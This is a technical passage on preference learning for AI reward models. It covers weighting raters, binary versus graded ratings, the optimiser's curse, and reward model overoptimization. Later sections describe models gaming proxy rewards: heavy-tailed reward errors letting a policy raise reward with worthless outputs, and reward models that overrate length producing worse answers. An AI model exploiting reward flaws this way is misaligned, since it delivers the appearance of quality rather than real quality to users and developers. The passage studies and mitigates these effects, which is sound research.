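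Weighting annotators by their reliability can overrule a majority. If an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, assuming that their errors are independent and that A and B were equally likely to win beforehand. The method then gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, and drops ties.

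With one language model, this raised the win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimization to 46.6%. With another, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the other results improved, some substantially. One of the two datasets did not identify its annotators, so the team treated all labels in the same position as coming from one person, which makes that dataset's reliability estimates hard to interpret.

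The share of pairs classified as ties rose from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other. Huang and colleagues regard these extra ties as ambiguous or noisy cases that would have degraded the model. That is reasonable if each pair has a true answer. They describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct, but their calculation still treats departures from it as errors. If annotators disagreed because they wanted different things, the method has removed some of the clearest evidence of those differences.

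### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The others may not be able to afford college unless they learn about the grant.

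Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and give 7 to an answer without the grant information and 6 to an answer with it. The other 20% have low incomes and give the same answers 2 and 10. The answer without the information averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0, and the answer with it averages 6.8, so regression on the ratings favours including it. But in comparisons, 80% of users choose the answer without it, so a Bradley-Terry model gives that answer the higher utility. The comparisons would be the same whether low-income users preferred the answer with the information by one point or by a hundred.

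With more than two answers, comparisons do not always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This is equivalent to a voting rule called Borda count. Consider three answers and two groups of raters:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 5 | 0 |
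| Utility for 40% of raters | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average utility | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

P has the highest average, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The fitted model still ranks Q first because everyone prefers Q to R. Averages and comparisons give the same order if differences between raters add independent random variation, of the same kind, to every answer's score. The orders can differ when raters disagree much more about some answers than about others.

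The problem with averaging is that it assumes a point means the same to everyone. But correcting for scale can remove real differences in how strongly people feel. Subtracting each student's mean and dividing by their spread turns the low-income students' 2 and 10 into −1 and 1, and the high-income students' 7 and 6 into 1 and −1. The answer without the grant information now wins by 0.6 to −0.6, as in a majority vote. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a wide spread comes from strong feelings or from a habit of using the whole scale. Leaving the scale alone favours people who exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

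Their own method, distributional preference learning, keeps a range of utilities for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

F((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where F is the bell-curve probability used earlier. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed utility levels. Unlike the standard deviation of a posterior, this spread represents differences in what raters want or how they judge, so more data does not remove it.

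They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but did not include this information in the model's input. The responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The low combined figure suggests that the labels mix different standards.

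The spread can also guide the choice of response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. The version with fixed levels did so for 32% when it ranked responses by their means, but for only 13% when it ranked them by a utility near the bottom of each response's range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Ranking by low utilities lets the people who like a response least block it. This works better for harmful requests than for the Pell Grant example, where high-income students could be the ones who object.

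Ratings of the same answer can vary widely because raters have different values or because they are careless. Having the same people rate the answer again can help to separate the two causes. If the ratings have a variance of 6, and we estimate that 2 comes from noise (using retests) and 1 from differences in leniency (using outputs the raters have in common), the remaining 3 reflects lasting disagreement about that answer.

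### Whose ratings count

Methods that estimate raters' reliability from their agreement cannot distinguish a rater who makes mistakes from one who holds a minority preference. Suppose nobody makes errors, but 20% of raters disagree with the other 80% in 30% of comparisons. A method that assumes each comparison has one correct answer will usually pick the majority's, so the minority will appear to be right only 70% of the time. Weighting votes by this estimated reliability reduces the minority's share of the vote from 20% to 15%, which makes the comparisons on which the groups differ look less contested than they are.

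A developer corrects an error by giving less weight to a rater who thinks a fixed-rate mortgage can never cost more than a variable one. But if the developer gives less weight to low-income students because they are outnumbered, that is a decision about whom the chatbot should serve. Using equal weights is also a decision, because the result then depends on the mix of people the developer recruited. A developer might defend either choice, but not by estimating the raters' reliability more accurately.

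The same issue arises when testing a reward model or classifier. For questions with no objective answer, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend comparing the model with one rater at a time and averaging the results, rather than comparing it with the majority vote. For example, if a classifier passes one comment that 60% of people find dehumanising and another that 90% do, it agrees with 40% of people on the first and 10% on the second, but a comparison with the majority vote would count both as completely wrong.

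They recommend the same method for tasks with a true answer if mistakes on obvious cases are worse than mistakes on borderline ones. Resnick and colleagues prove that if all mistakes are equally harmful, no fixed number of raters guarantees that a classifier will get the same score it would get against the true answers. In that case, a developer needs another source of correct answers, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour or someone to check the arithmetic in the claim about fixed-rate mortgages.

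## How much information a liked-or-disliked cutoff keeps

Even if every rater uses the scale in the same way, reducing a score to a like or a dislike discards some of its information about utility. The loss depends mainly on how far the answer is from the cutoff. If the noise is normally distributed, about a third of the information is lost for an answer at the cutoff, and nearly all of it is lost for an answer far above the cutoff.

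### The information in one like

Suppose n raters score an answer with utility u, and their noise is independent with standard deviation s. The average of their scores has variance s²/n. If the raters instead say only whether they like the answer, and the developer knows the cutoff c and the noise s, the developer can work back from the share of likes to u. The variance of that estimate follows in three steps:

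1. The probability of a like is Φ(z), where z = (u − c)/s and Φ is the bell-curve version of the function F used earlier. The share of likes among n raters therefore has variance Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))/n.
2. If u rises by a small amount, the probability of a like rises by φ(z)/s times that amount, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. An error in the share of likes therefore becomes an error in u that is s/φ(z) times as large.
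3. Multiplying the variance in step 1 by the square of this factor gives s² × Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)) / (n × φ(z)²).

Dividing the variance of the average score by this result gives the fraction of the information that a like or dislike keeps:

φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))).

| Distance from the cutoff, z | Share of likes | Information kept | Likes or dislikes needed to match 10 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 16 |
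| 0.5 | 69% | 0.58 | 17 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 23 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.13 | 76 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.015 | 686 |

The same fractions apply below the cutoff. They assume many raters, and with few raters the loss can be greater. If an answer's utility is three standard deviations of the noise above the cutoff and 100 people rate it, there is an 87% chance that all of them like it. If they all do, the utility that best fits the data is infinite, and a sensible estimate requires a prior.

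A short scale comes fairly close to an ideal score with no rounding and no upper limit. With s = 1, a five-point form with cutoffs at 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 keeps 0.91 of that score's information for an answer worth 6 and 0.64 for an answer worth 8. A single cutoff at 6 keeps 0.64 and 0.13 for the same two answers.

The overall loss depends on how the answers are spread around the cutoff. In the earlier example, where the explanations' average utility is 6, one score per explanation accounts for 67% of the variance in utility. One like or dislike accounts for 42% if the cutoff is 6, and 33% if it is 8.

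### Telling good from excellent

To see what this means for ranking, suppose the cutoff is 6 and s = 1, and a developer wants to put the better of two answers first 95% of the time. The approximate number of ratings needed for each answer is:

| The answers are worth | Scores | Likes or dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 6.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6.5 and 7.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 7.5 and 8.5 | 6 | 50 |
| 8.5 and 9.5 | 6 | 490 |

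A cutoff therefore works well for telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. It keeps the most information about answers near the boundary, which are the hardest to classify. It keeps little information about an answer worth 9, but a few likes are enough to show that such an answer is acceptable. The cutoff works poorly for choosing the best of several good answers.

Online marketplaces have this problem because most of their ratings are very high. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that 74% of guest reviews on Airbnb give five stars and that the average eBay seller gets 99.3% positive ratings. Under the bell-curve model, a seller with 99.3% positive ratings is about 2.5 noise deviations above the cutoff, where a rating keeps only about 5% of the information in a full score. The median eBay seller has 100% positive ratings, so the share of positive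 ratings can't be used to rank at least half of the sellers against each other.

### Why noise helps

Noise always makes scores less informative, but likes and dislikes can't rank two answers on the same side of the cutoff without it, because raters would like every answer above the cutoff and dislike every answer below it. Suppose one answer is half a standard deviation of the noise above the cutoff and another is a full standard deviation above it. Raters like the first 69% of the time and the second 84% of the time, so about 40 ratings of each are enough to put them in the right order 95% of the time.

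The next table shows this for an answer one point above the cutoff, with 1,000 raters. The last two columns give the typical error in the estimate of u.

| Noise s | Share of likes | Error from scores | Error from likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 0.008 | No usable estimate |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 0.063 | 0.083 |

With s = 0.25, there is a 97% chance that all 1,000 raters like the answer, so the developer learns only that it is well above the cutoff. The best noise level for likes is about 0.64, which gives an error of 0.041. More noise makes the ratings less reliable, and less noise makes them too uniform. Scores still give a smaller error than likes at every noise level.

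Engineers call this effect dithering when they add noise on purpose before rounding a signal. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) found it in the harder problem of filling in a large table of users' opinions of films from a small sample of likes and dislikes. They assume that a few numbers for each user and each film largely determine the opinions. In the simplest case, a user's opinion of a film is the user's number times the film's number.

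Suppose two users have the numbers 1 and 3, and two films have the numbers 2 and −1. Multiplying these gives opinions of 2 and −1 for the first user, and 6 and −3 for the second. If users like every film for which their opinion is above 0, and there is no noise, both like the first film and dislike the second. The same would be true if the users' numbers were 5 and 1 and the films' were 0.1 and −8, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases even with a complete table of likes.

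With noise, the frequency of likes among similar users and films reveals the size of the opinions as well as their direction. Davenport and colleagues prove that if the noise is about as large as the opinions, likes recover the table as well as unrounded scores would, up to a constant factor. This result still allows for a loss of a third of the information or more. In their simulations, on tables with 500 rows and 500 columns, the estimates were best with moderate noise and poor with very little or a great deal, as with the single answer above.

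### Film ratings cut to one bit

Davenport and colleagues also tested their method on real data, where liked-or-disliked labels seemed to give better predictions than full ratings. They took 100,000 ratings from the film site MovieLens, on a scale of 1 to 5, and converted them to "above average" or "below average", with the cutoff at about 3.5. They fitted their model to 95,000 of these labels and predicted the other 5,000. For comparison, they gave a standard method the original 1-to-5 ratings and checked whether its predictions fell on the right side of its own average.

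| Original rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to two classes | 79% | 73% | 58% | 75% | 89% | 73% |
| Fitted to full ratings | 64% | 56% | 44% | 65% | 75% | 60% |

Discarding detail cannot add information, so the difference must come from how the two methods use the data. Davenport and colleagues suggest that the standard method does worse because it has to predict a number close to 5 for every film a user rated 5, even if the user's enthusiasm goes far beyond what the scale can express. Squared error has this ceiling problem in general. The two-class method treats a like only as evidence that the user's opinion was above the cutoff.

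An ordinal model treats a 5 in the same way and still uses the difference between a 4 and a 5. Davenport and colleagues left models with more than two categories for future work, so their experiment doesn't include the most relevant competitor. The comparison also somewhat favours the two-class method, because the test measures only how well each method predicts which side of 3.5 a rating falls on, which is what the two-class method is trained to predict. The standard method's 60% is low, because about 55% of the ratings in this dataset are 4s or 5s and always guessing "above average" would have done almost as well.

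The experiment is good evidence that a poor model of the rating scale can do more harm than discarding most of the scale. A developer who has full ratings therefore has a reason to use an ordinal model, but not to reduce the ratings to liked or disliked.

### A case where binary data win

In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study comparisons in which people say how much better one item is than another. They prove that reducing these answers to "better" or "worse" can give a more accurate ranking. Their result concerns pairs rather than single ratings, but a liked-or-disliked cutoff raises the same question of whether the size of an answer is worth keeping.

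In their model, an answer has a direction and a size, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" up to some maximum K. The direction depends on the difference in utility between the two items, but the size doesn't. A rater who prefers A is just as likely to call it "much better" when the two items are almost equal as when A is far superior. To rank the items, the developer adds up the answers, counting "A is better by 3" as +3 for A and "B is better by 1" as −1.

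Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and the sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 whichever item a rater prefers. The average size is 2, so each answer adds an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 to A's total, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the developer counts only the direction, each answer adds an average of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The ratio of average to standard deviation is 0.18 with sizes and 0.20 without them. After 100 comparisons, the total with sizes puts the wrong item first about 3.5% of the time, compared with about 2.2% for the count of directions.

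The sizes do harm here because they act as random weights, making one rater's vote count four times as much as another's for reasons unrelated to the items. Xu and colleagues show that the harm grows as the sizes vary more, and that the advantage of counting directions grows with the number of comparisons. With few comparisons, using the sizes sometimes gave better results in their simulations. This is probably because counts of directions tie more often, and Xu and colleagues treat a tie as an error.

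The result depends as much on adding up the answers as on the model. If a developer fitted this model by maximum likelihood instead, the sizes would cancel out of the calculation, and graded answers would give the same ranking as binary ones. The graded data are therefore no worse than the binary data, and only look worse because adding up the answers gives larger ones more weight.

The conclusion reverses if sizes do reflect the strength of preference. Suppose each rater perceives the difference between A and B with bell-curve noise, reports its exact size, and prefers A 60% of the time as before. The average reported difference is then 0.25 standard deviations of the noise, and the total over 100 comparisons has the wrong sign only about 0.6% of the time. Counting only which option each rater prefers still gives the wrong answer about 2.2% of the time.

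A developer can find out which model is closer to the truth by having many people compare the same pairs. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the share of answers that say "much better" is the same for every pair and for both sides of a disagreement. Under bell-curve noise, it varies a great deal. If raters say "much better" when they perceive a difference of more than one noise deviation, the shares are:

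| Share who say "much better" | 60% of raters prefer A | 95% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Among raters who prefer A | 38% | 78% |
| Among raters who prefer B | 26% | 8% |

Xu and colleagues look at real data, including basketball scores, MovieLens ratings and GPT-4's ratings of language models' answers. They find that large differences are rarer than small ones, but both models predict this, so the finding doesn't help to choose between them. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* experiments, giving more weight to strong preferences improved a reward model, which is some evidence that the size of a preference carries information.

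Their test on MovieLens seems to support using binary data. They took films with at least 200 ratings and compared each pair using the people who had rated both. For 70% of these people, they added up either the differences in rating or only the directions of those differences. They then used the sign of the total to predict which film the other 30% preferred. Directions gave more accurate predictions, and did so far too consistently over the many pairs to be due to chance.

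However, a method scores well on the test by predicting what most people prefer, which is what counting directions measures. Suppose 60 people rate film A one point above film B, and 40 people rate B two points above A. Counting directions puts A ahead by 60 to 40, while adding up the differences puts B ahead by 80 points to 60. Predicting that a new viewer will prefer A is right 60% of the time, but B has the higher average rating. As with the Pell Grant answers, the majority and the average favour different options, and greater accuracy on this test does not show whether to follow the majority or the average.

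### Changing the cutoff between raters

If a developer learns little about excellent answers from a fixed cutoff, they can ask some raters a stricter question. Shan and colleagues point out that "did you have a positive experience?" gets far more positive replies than "was your experience the best you have ever had?" Differences between raters' own cutoffs have a similar effect, but here the developer chooses the cutoffs and knows what they are.

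Shan and colleagues score a ranking by the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, with ties counting as zero. They describe each item by its rank in the population, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume at first that the developer counts likes. Under these conditions, the best design for k raters has no noise and gives each rater a different cutoff, with the cutoffs evenly spaced between 0 and 1.

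With k = 4, the cutoffs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An item at 0.7 gets three likes, from the raters with the three lowest cutoffs. The number of likes, from zero to four, splits the items into five equal groups, and the ranking is right for any two items in different groups. Two random items share a group one time in five, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. For any k, the score is 1 − 1/(k + 1).

The developer can do better by choosing each cutoff after seeing the previous answers, as in a guessing game. For the item at 0.7, the four questions are:

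1. Is it above 0.5? Yes.
2. Is it above 0.75? No.
3. Is it above 0.625? Yes.
4. Is it above 0.6875? Yes.

The item must lie between 0.6875 and 0.75. Four answers can separate 16 equal groups in this way, so the score is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94. With k answers, the score is 1 − 1/2^k. If the cutoffs didn't depend on earlier answers, it would take 15 raters to do as well.

| Design with four noiseless raters | Groups | Ranking score |
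|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 2 | 0.50 |
| Four evenly spaced cutoffs | 5 | 0.80 |
| Two cutoffs at a time, the second pair chosen after the first answers | 9 | 0.89 |
| Each cutoff chosen after the previous answer | 16 | 0.94 |

The adaptive design works only if the developer ranks items by the whole sequence of answers. For example, an item at 0.45, which is below average, and an item at 0.9, which is near the top, both get three likes and one "no". Only the position of the "no" distinguishes them, since it comes first for the lower item and last for the higher one. Shan and colleagues prove that if the developer keeps counting likes, no adaptive scheme can beat the evenly spaced cutoffs, because four raters can produce only five different totals.

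These optimal scores assume that the developer can word questions precisely enough to remove noise from the answers, which nobody can do for the mortgage explanation. If the noise follows a bell curve, a like or dislike keeps at most 64% of the information in a score, wherever the cutoff is. Four perfectly placed questions therefore carry about as much information as 2.5 scores, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters instead of halving with each new answer. Early noise is particularly harmful. If the first rater wrongly says that the item at 0.7 is below 0.5, the later questions can only place it in the bottom half. Using the answers to update a posterior would avoid this, but would also give up the exact ranking rule behind the score of 0.94.

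Spreading the cutoffs still helps with noisy raters, though it has a cost. With s = 1 and four raters, the total information, in units of one full score, is:

| Cutoffs | Answer worth 6 | Answer worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 and 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The spread more than doubles the information about the better answer but loses about a third of the information about the other. Shan and colleagues prove that when items are ranked by number of likes, a developer can always gain by splitting one noisy question into two suitable ones. Suppose every rater has a 40% chance of liking an item. The developer could instead ask half of the raters a question that gives an 80% chance of a like, and the other half a question that gives a 0% chance. The average is still 40%, but the variance of the total number of likes from two raters, one from each half, falls from 0.48 to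 0.16. Shan and colleagues do not work out how quickly the gains from many cutoffs shrink as answers become noisier.

Wording questions to roughly match a chosen cutoff seems possible. Shan and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari in which 200 online workers judged whether ten short English paragraphs were at least as good as a given adjective, from "Abysmal" to "Phenomenal". A suitable mix of adjectives produced close to the intended share of positive answers, except for the worst paragraphs, which none of the questions could separate. The best design mostly used "Fair" for ranking all the paragraphs, and used "Good" more often for picking out the top ones.

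### Information per minute

A two-answer form yields less information per rating, but it could make up for this if people filled it in much faster. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) propose comparing forms by the information they yield per second. They measure information in bits. One bit is the information in a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

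Researchers can't observe a person's preference directly, so they use retests, in which the person rates the same film twice. If the preference stayed the same and the errors in the two ratings were independent, one rating can't provide more information about the other than either provides about the preference. Memory of the first rating would make the estimate of this information too high.

Data from the experiment in *Is seeing believing?* give estimates of 0.42 bits per rating for a two-point scale, 0.83 for a six-point scale and 0.81 for a ten-point scale. A two-point scale would carry about 0.42 bits if likes and dislikes were equally common and people repeated their first answer 86% of the time. The six-point scale keeps nearly twice as much information as the two-point scale, with no measurable gain from using ten points.

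The time that each form takes comes from Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*. In their online survey, 348 people rated films they remembered and product reviews that they read on the page. The average time per item, in seconds, was:

| | Like button only | Thumbs up or down | Five stars | 100-point slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.12 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 5.13 |
| Product reviews | 13.59 | 15.47 | 16.39 | 17.06 |

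Rating on a five-star scale took only 5% or 6% longer than rating with thumbs, and over both kinds of item the difference was not statistically significant. Kluver and colleagues combined the two studies and estimated 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale. These estimates are rough, since different people took part in the two studies and Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale. But thumbs would have to be nearly twice as fast to match the ten-point scale, and they were only slightly faster than five stars.

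The case for a longer scale is probably stronger for chatbot answers. Reading takes most of the time, as it did with the product reviews, so an extra second spent choosing a score adds little to the minute a rater spends on the mortgage explanation. Sparling and Sen also found that 83% of people liked using five stars, while 54% liked using thumbs. A developer who pays raters by the hour therefore has little reason to give them only two options, unless the task has only two meaningful answers.

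Voluntary feedback is different because people can ignore the form. In the survey, people rated 73.9% of items with thumbs, 69.5% with five stars and 67.9% with the slider. These differences are too small to cancel the extra information in a longer scale, but the participants had signed up to rate things, unlike ordinary users. *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance* (2022) reports that even a small drop in the amount of feedback usually affected recommendations more than a coarser scale did.

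According to the information formula, if a thumbs button gets twice as many responses as a 10-point form, it provides more total information about answers within about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise from the cutoff. For an answer two standard deviations above the cutoff, the button would need more than seven times as many responses as the form to provide more information.

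## What happens when a system optimises the fitted utility

Suppose 100 outputs get one rating each, and a developer picks the output with the highest rating. If the outputs' utilities and the rating noise each have a variance of 1, the highest rating is on average about 3.5 above the mean. That output's utility is on average only about 1.8 above the mean, and the rest is rating error.

Each rating is still unbiased. But to come first out of 100, an output usually needs a lucky rating as well as a high utility, and with equal variances each contributes half of the lead. The overestimate grows as the developer searches more outputs:

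| Outputs searched | Top rating | True utility of the chosen output | Utility of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The chosen output also gets better in every row, so the search is still worthwhile, but the developer overestimates how good the result is. More ratings improve the choice and reduce the overestimate. With four ratings for each of 100 outputs, the chosen output's true utility rises from 1.8 to 2.2 and the overestimate falls from 1.8 to 0.6.

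### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be substantial even with few options. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly best. On average, the disappointment is 0.54 when the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, but only 0.07 when they are worth −3, 0 and 3. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.

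Their remedy is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean before choosing. In the example with 100 outputs, this shrinks the top rating from 3.5 to 1.8, which is the chosen output's true utility on average. If the prior and the noise model are right, the developer doesn't need to correct further for searching 100 outputs instead of 10, because the other outputs' ratings add no information about the chosen output's utility.

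If the prior is wrong, shrinkage corrects too little or too much. A developer who thought utilities had a variance of 4 would shrink the top rating only to 2.8, a point too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that they used a hierarchical analysis, which treats the prior's parameters as unknown and infers them from the estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) goes further by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between online experiments, so the results depend less on a single shared setting.

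Even a perfect correction may give the developer a better forecast without changing which output is chosen. If the noise is normally distributed, shrinkage changes the ranking only when outputs differ in uncertainty, as A and B did earlier, or have different priors.

### When more optimisation makes outputs worse

In the first table, the chosen output improves as the search gets larger. With real reward models, outputs can instead get worse as their scores rise past a certain point.

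In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had the gold model compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised responses against each smaller model and scored them with the gold model.

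One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation in both by KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of responses is from the original one. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 when n = 100.

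The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 responses, reaches its peak of 1.00 at about the best of 150, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in a new experiment that went up to 60,000.

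Larger reward models and more data both gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data size, and that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

The labels in this experiment had no noise, because the preferred response was always the one the gold model scored higher. The decline therefore came from the small models' failure to reproduce the gold model's scores on new responses. Noise in human ratings would be another source of error.

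The optimiser's curse cannot explain the decline either. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula for a score that equals true utility plus independent bell-curve noise. In that case a higher score always means higher expected utility, so the gold score should have kept rising. Either very large errors were more common than under a bell curve, or the errors depended on features of the responses.

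### Errors with heavy tails

A reward model can be wrong by any amount about an unfamiliar answer unless the developer imposes a limit, whereas a person rating the answer from 1 to 10 can be wrong by at most 9 points.

The result of optimisation depends heavily on how large the largest errors are. The next table gives the expected utility of an output with a given score when utilities have a variance of 1. The error has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in both columns, but in the last column it follows a distribution with heavier tails, a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

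| Score above the mean | Expected utility, bell-curve error | Expected utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With bell-curve errors, a score of 10 requires both a very good output and a large error. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a huge error alone than from an excellent output with a moderately large error, so the output is probably quite ordinary. Roughly one output in 5,000 scores above 10 with heavy-tailed errors, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with bell-curve errors.

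A developer who knew the shape of the error could use the last column as the posterior mean and prefer an output that scored 4 to one that scored 10. The rule that shrinkage preserves the order of outputs with one rating each doesn't hold here because it depends on bell-curve noise.

Developers commonly limit optimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may not help when errors in the reward have heavy tails. Suppose the original model produces some worthless output once in a million responses and the reward model scores it at 10,000. If the new model produces it once in a thousand responses, the average reward rises by about 10. Because the other 999 responses in a thousand are the same as before, the KL divergence is only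 about 0.006 and the average utility hardly changes.

The proof has two main conditions. The reward under the original model must have a finite average and a heavy upper tail, meaning that the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Utility must not have such a tail. For any target average reward, the model can then respond in a way that reaches the target with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but with utility no better than the original's. The proof doesn't show that training will find these ways of responding, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow.

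Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises expected utility without limit if error and utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. Independence is a demanding condition, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In one of their examples, outputs within one standard deviation of average utility have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from those middling outputs. They say that the chosen output's expected utility approaches 0 as the score rises. It should approach 1, the top of the middling range, because outputs there need the least error to reach a given score. With either limit, more optimisation eventually stops raising expected utility.

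They examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 chatbot responses looked like a bell curve. One model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random text did too, but the other's were ambiguous. A search for text with extremely high scores found only modest gains, which would have required a large KL divergence. This suggests light tails, although no search can cover every possible text.

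If the tails are light, dependence between errors and utility is the more likely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, as Kwa and colleagues say. For example, if a reward model overrates length, optimisation makes answers longer, and beyond a certain point the extra length makes them worse.

### Posterior means and penalties for uncertainty

A developer can also mark down outputs whose estimated utility is uncertain. This differs from shrinkage, although both are often called conservative. Suppose a familiar kind of answer has a posterior mean of 7.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while an unfamiliar one has a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The unfamiliar answer ranks first by posterior mean, but subtracting one standard deviation from each leaves 7.3 for the familiar answer and 7.0 for the unfamiliar one, which reverses the ranking.

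If the posterior is right, the penalty lowers expected utility by 0.4 points and isn't needed to avoid the optimiser's curse. It does reduce the risk of a bad answer, because the unfamiliar answer has about a 2% chance of being worth less than 6 and the familiar one has almost none. If the unfamiliar estimate is a point too high, the penalty also improves the average result, since the familiar answer is then worth 7.6 on average and the unfamiliar one 7.0.

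Its less obvious drawback is that the system keeps to outputs like those people have already rated, so nobody learns whether unfamiliar ones are better. The robot-hand program avoided this problem by asking the expert for a rating when its estimate for a grasp was uncertain, instead of rejecting the grasp.

The case for penalising uncertain scores is stronger for large reward models than for an exact posterior. A Gaussian process returns to the prior mean far from the rated outputs, so a strange output gets an average estimate. A neural network has no such built-in tendency, and the method of Yang and colleagues supplies a standard deviation for each score but leaves the score itself unchanged. A penalty partly makes up for the missing shrinkage towards the mean, but it lowers every uncertain estimate, including those below the mean that shrinkage would raise.

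The usual rules are closely related. The average score, the lowest score and a variance penalty are all limits or approximations of a single formula,

−(1/λ) × log(average of exp(−λ × score)),

where a larger λ means more caution. Suppose three reward models score an answer at 7, 8 and 9. When λ is near 0, the result is the average, 8. At λ = 1 it is 7.69, close to the 7.67 from subtracting half the variance. At λ = 10 it is 7.11, and it approaches the lowest score, 7, as λ grows further.

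### Ensembles with noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three of these rules on labels with random errors. They used a design like that of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and they reversed 25% of its comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained an ensemble of five small reward models on the same data.

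For best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, the ensemble improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the gold score still fell eventually if the developer optimised the average of the five scores. It didn't fall if the developer optimised the lowest score, or the average minus half the variance.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced the decline. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it, with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate the decline, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

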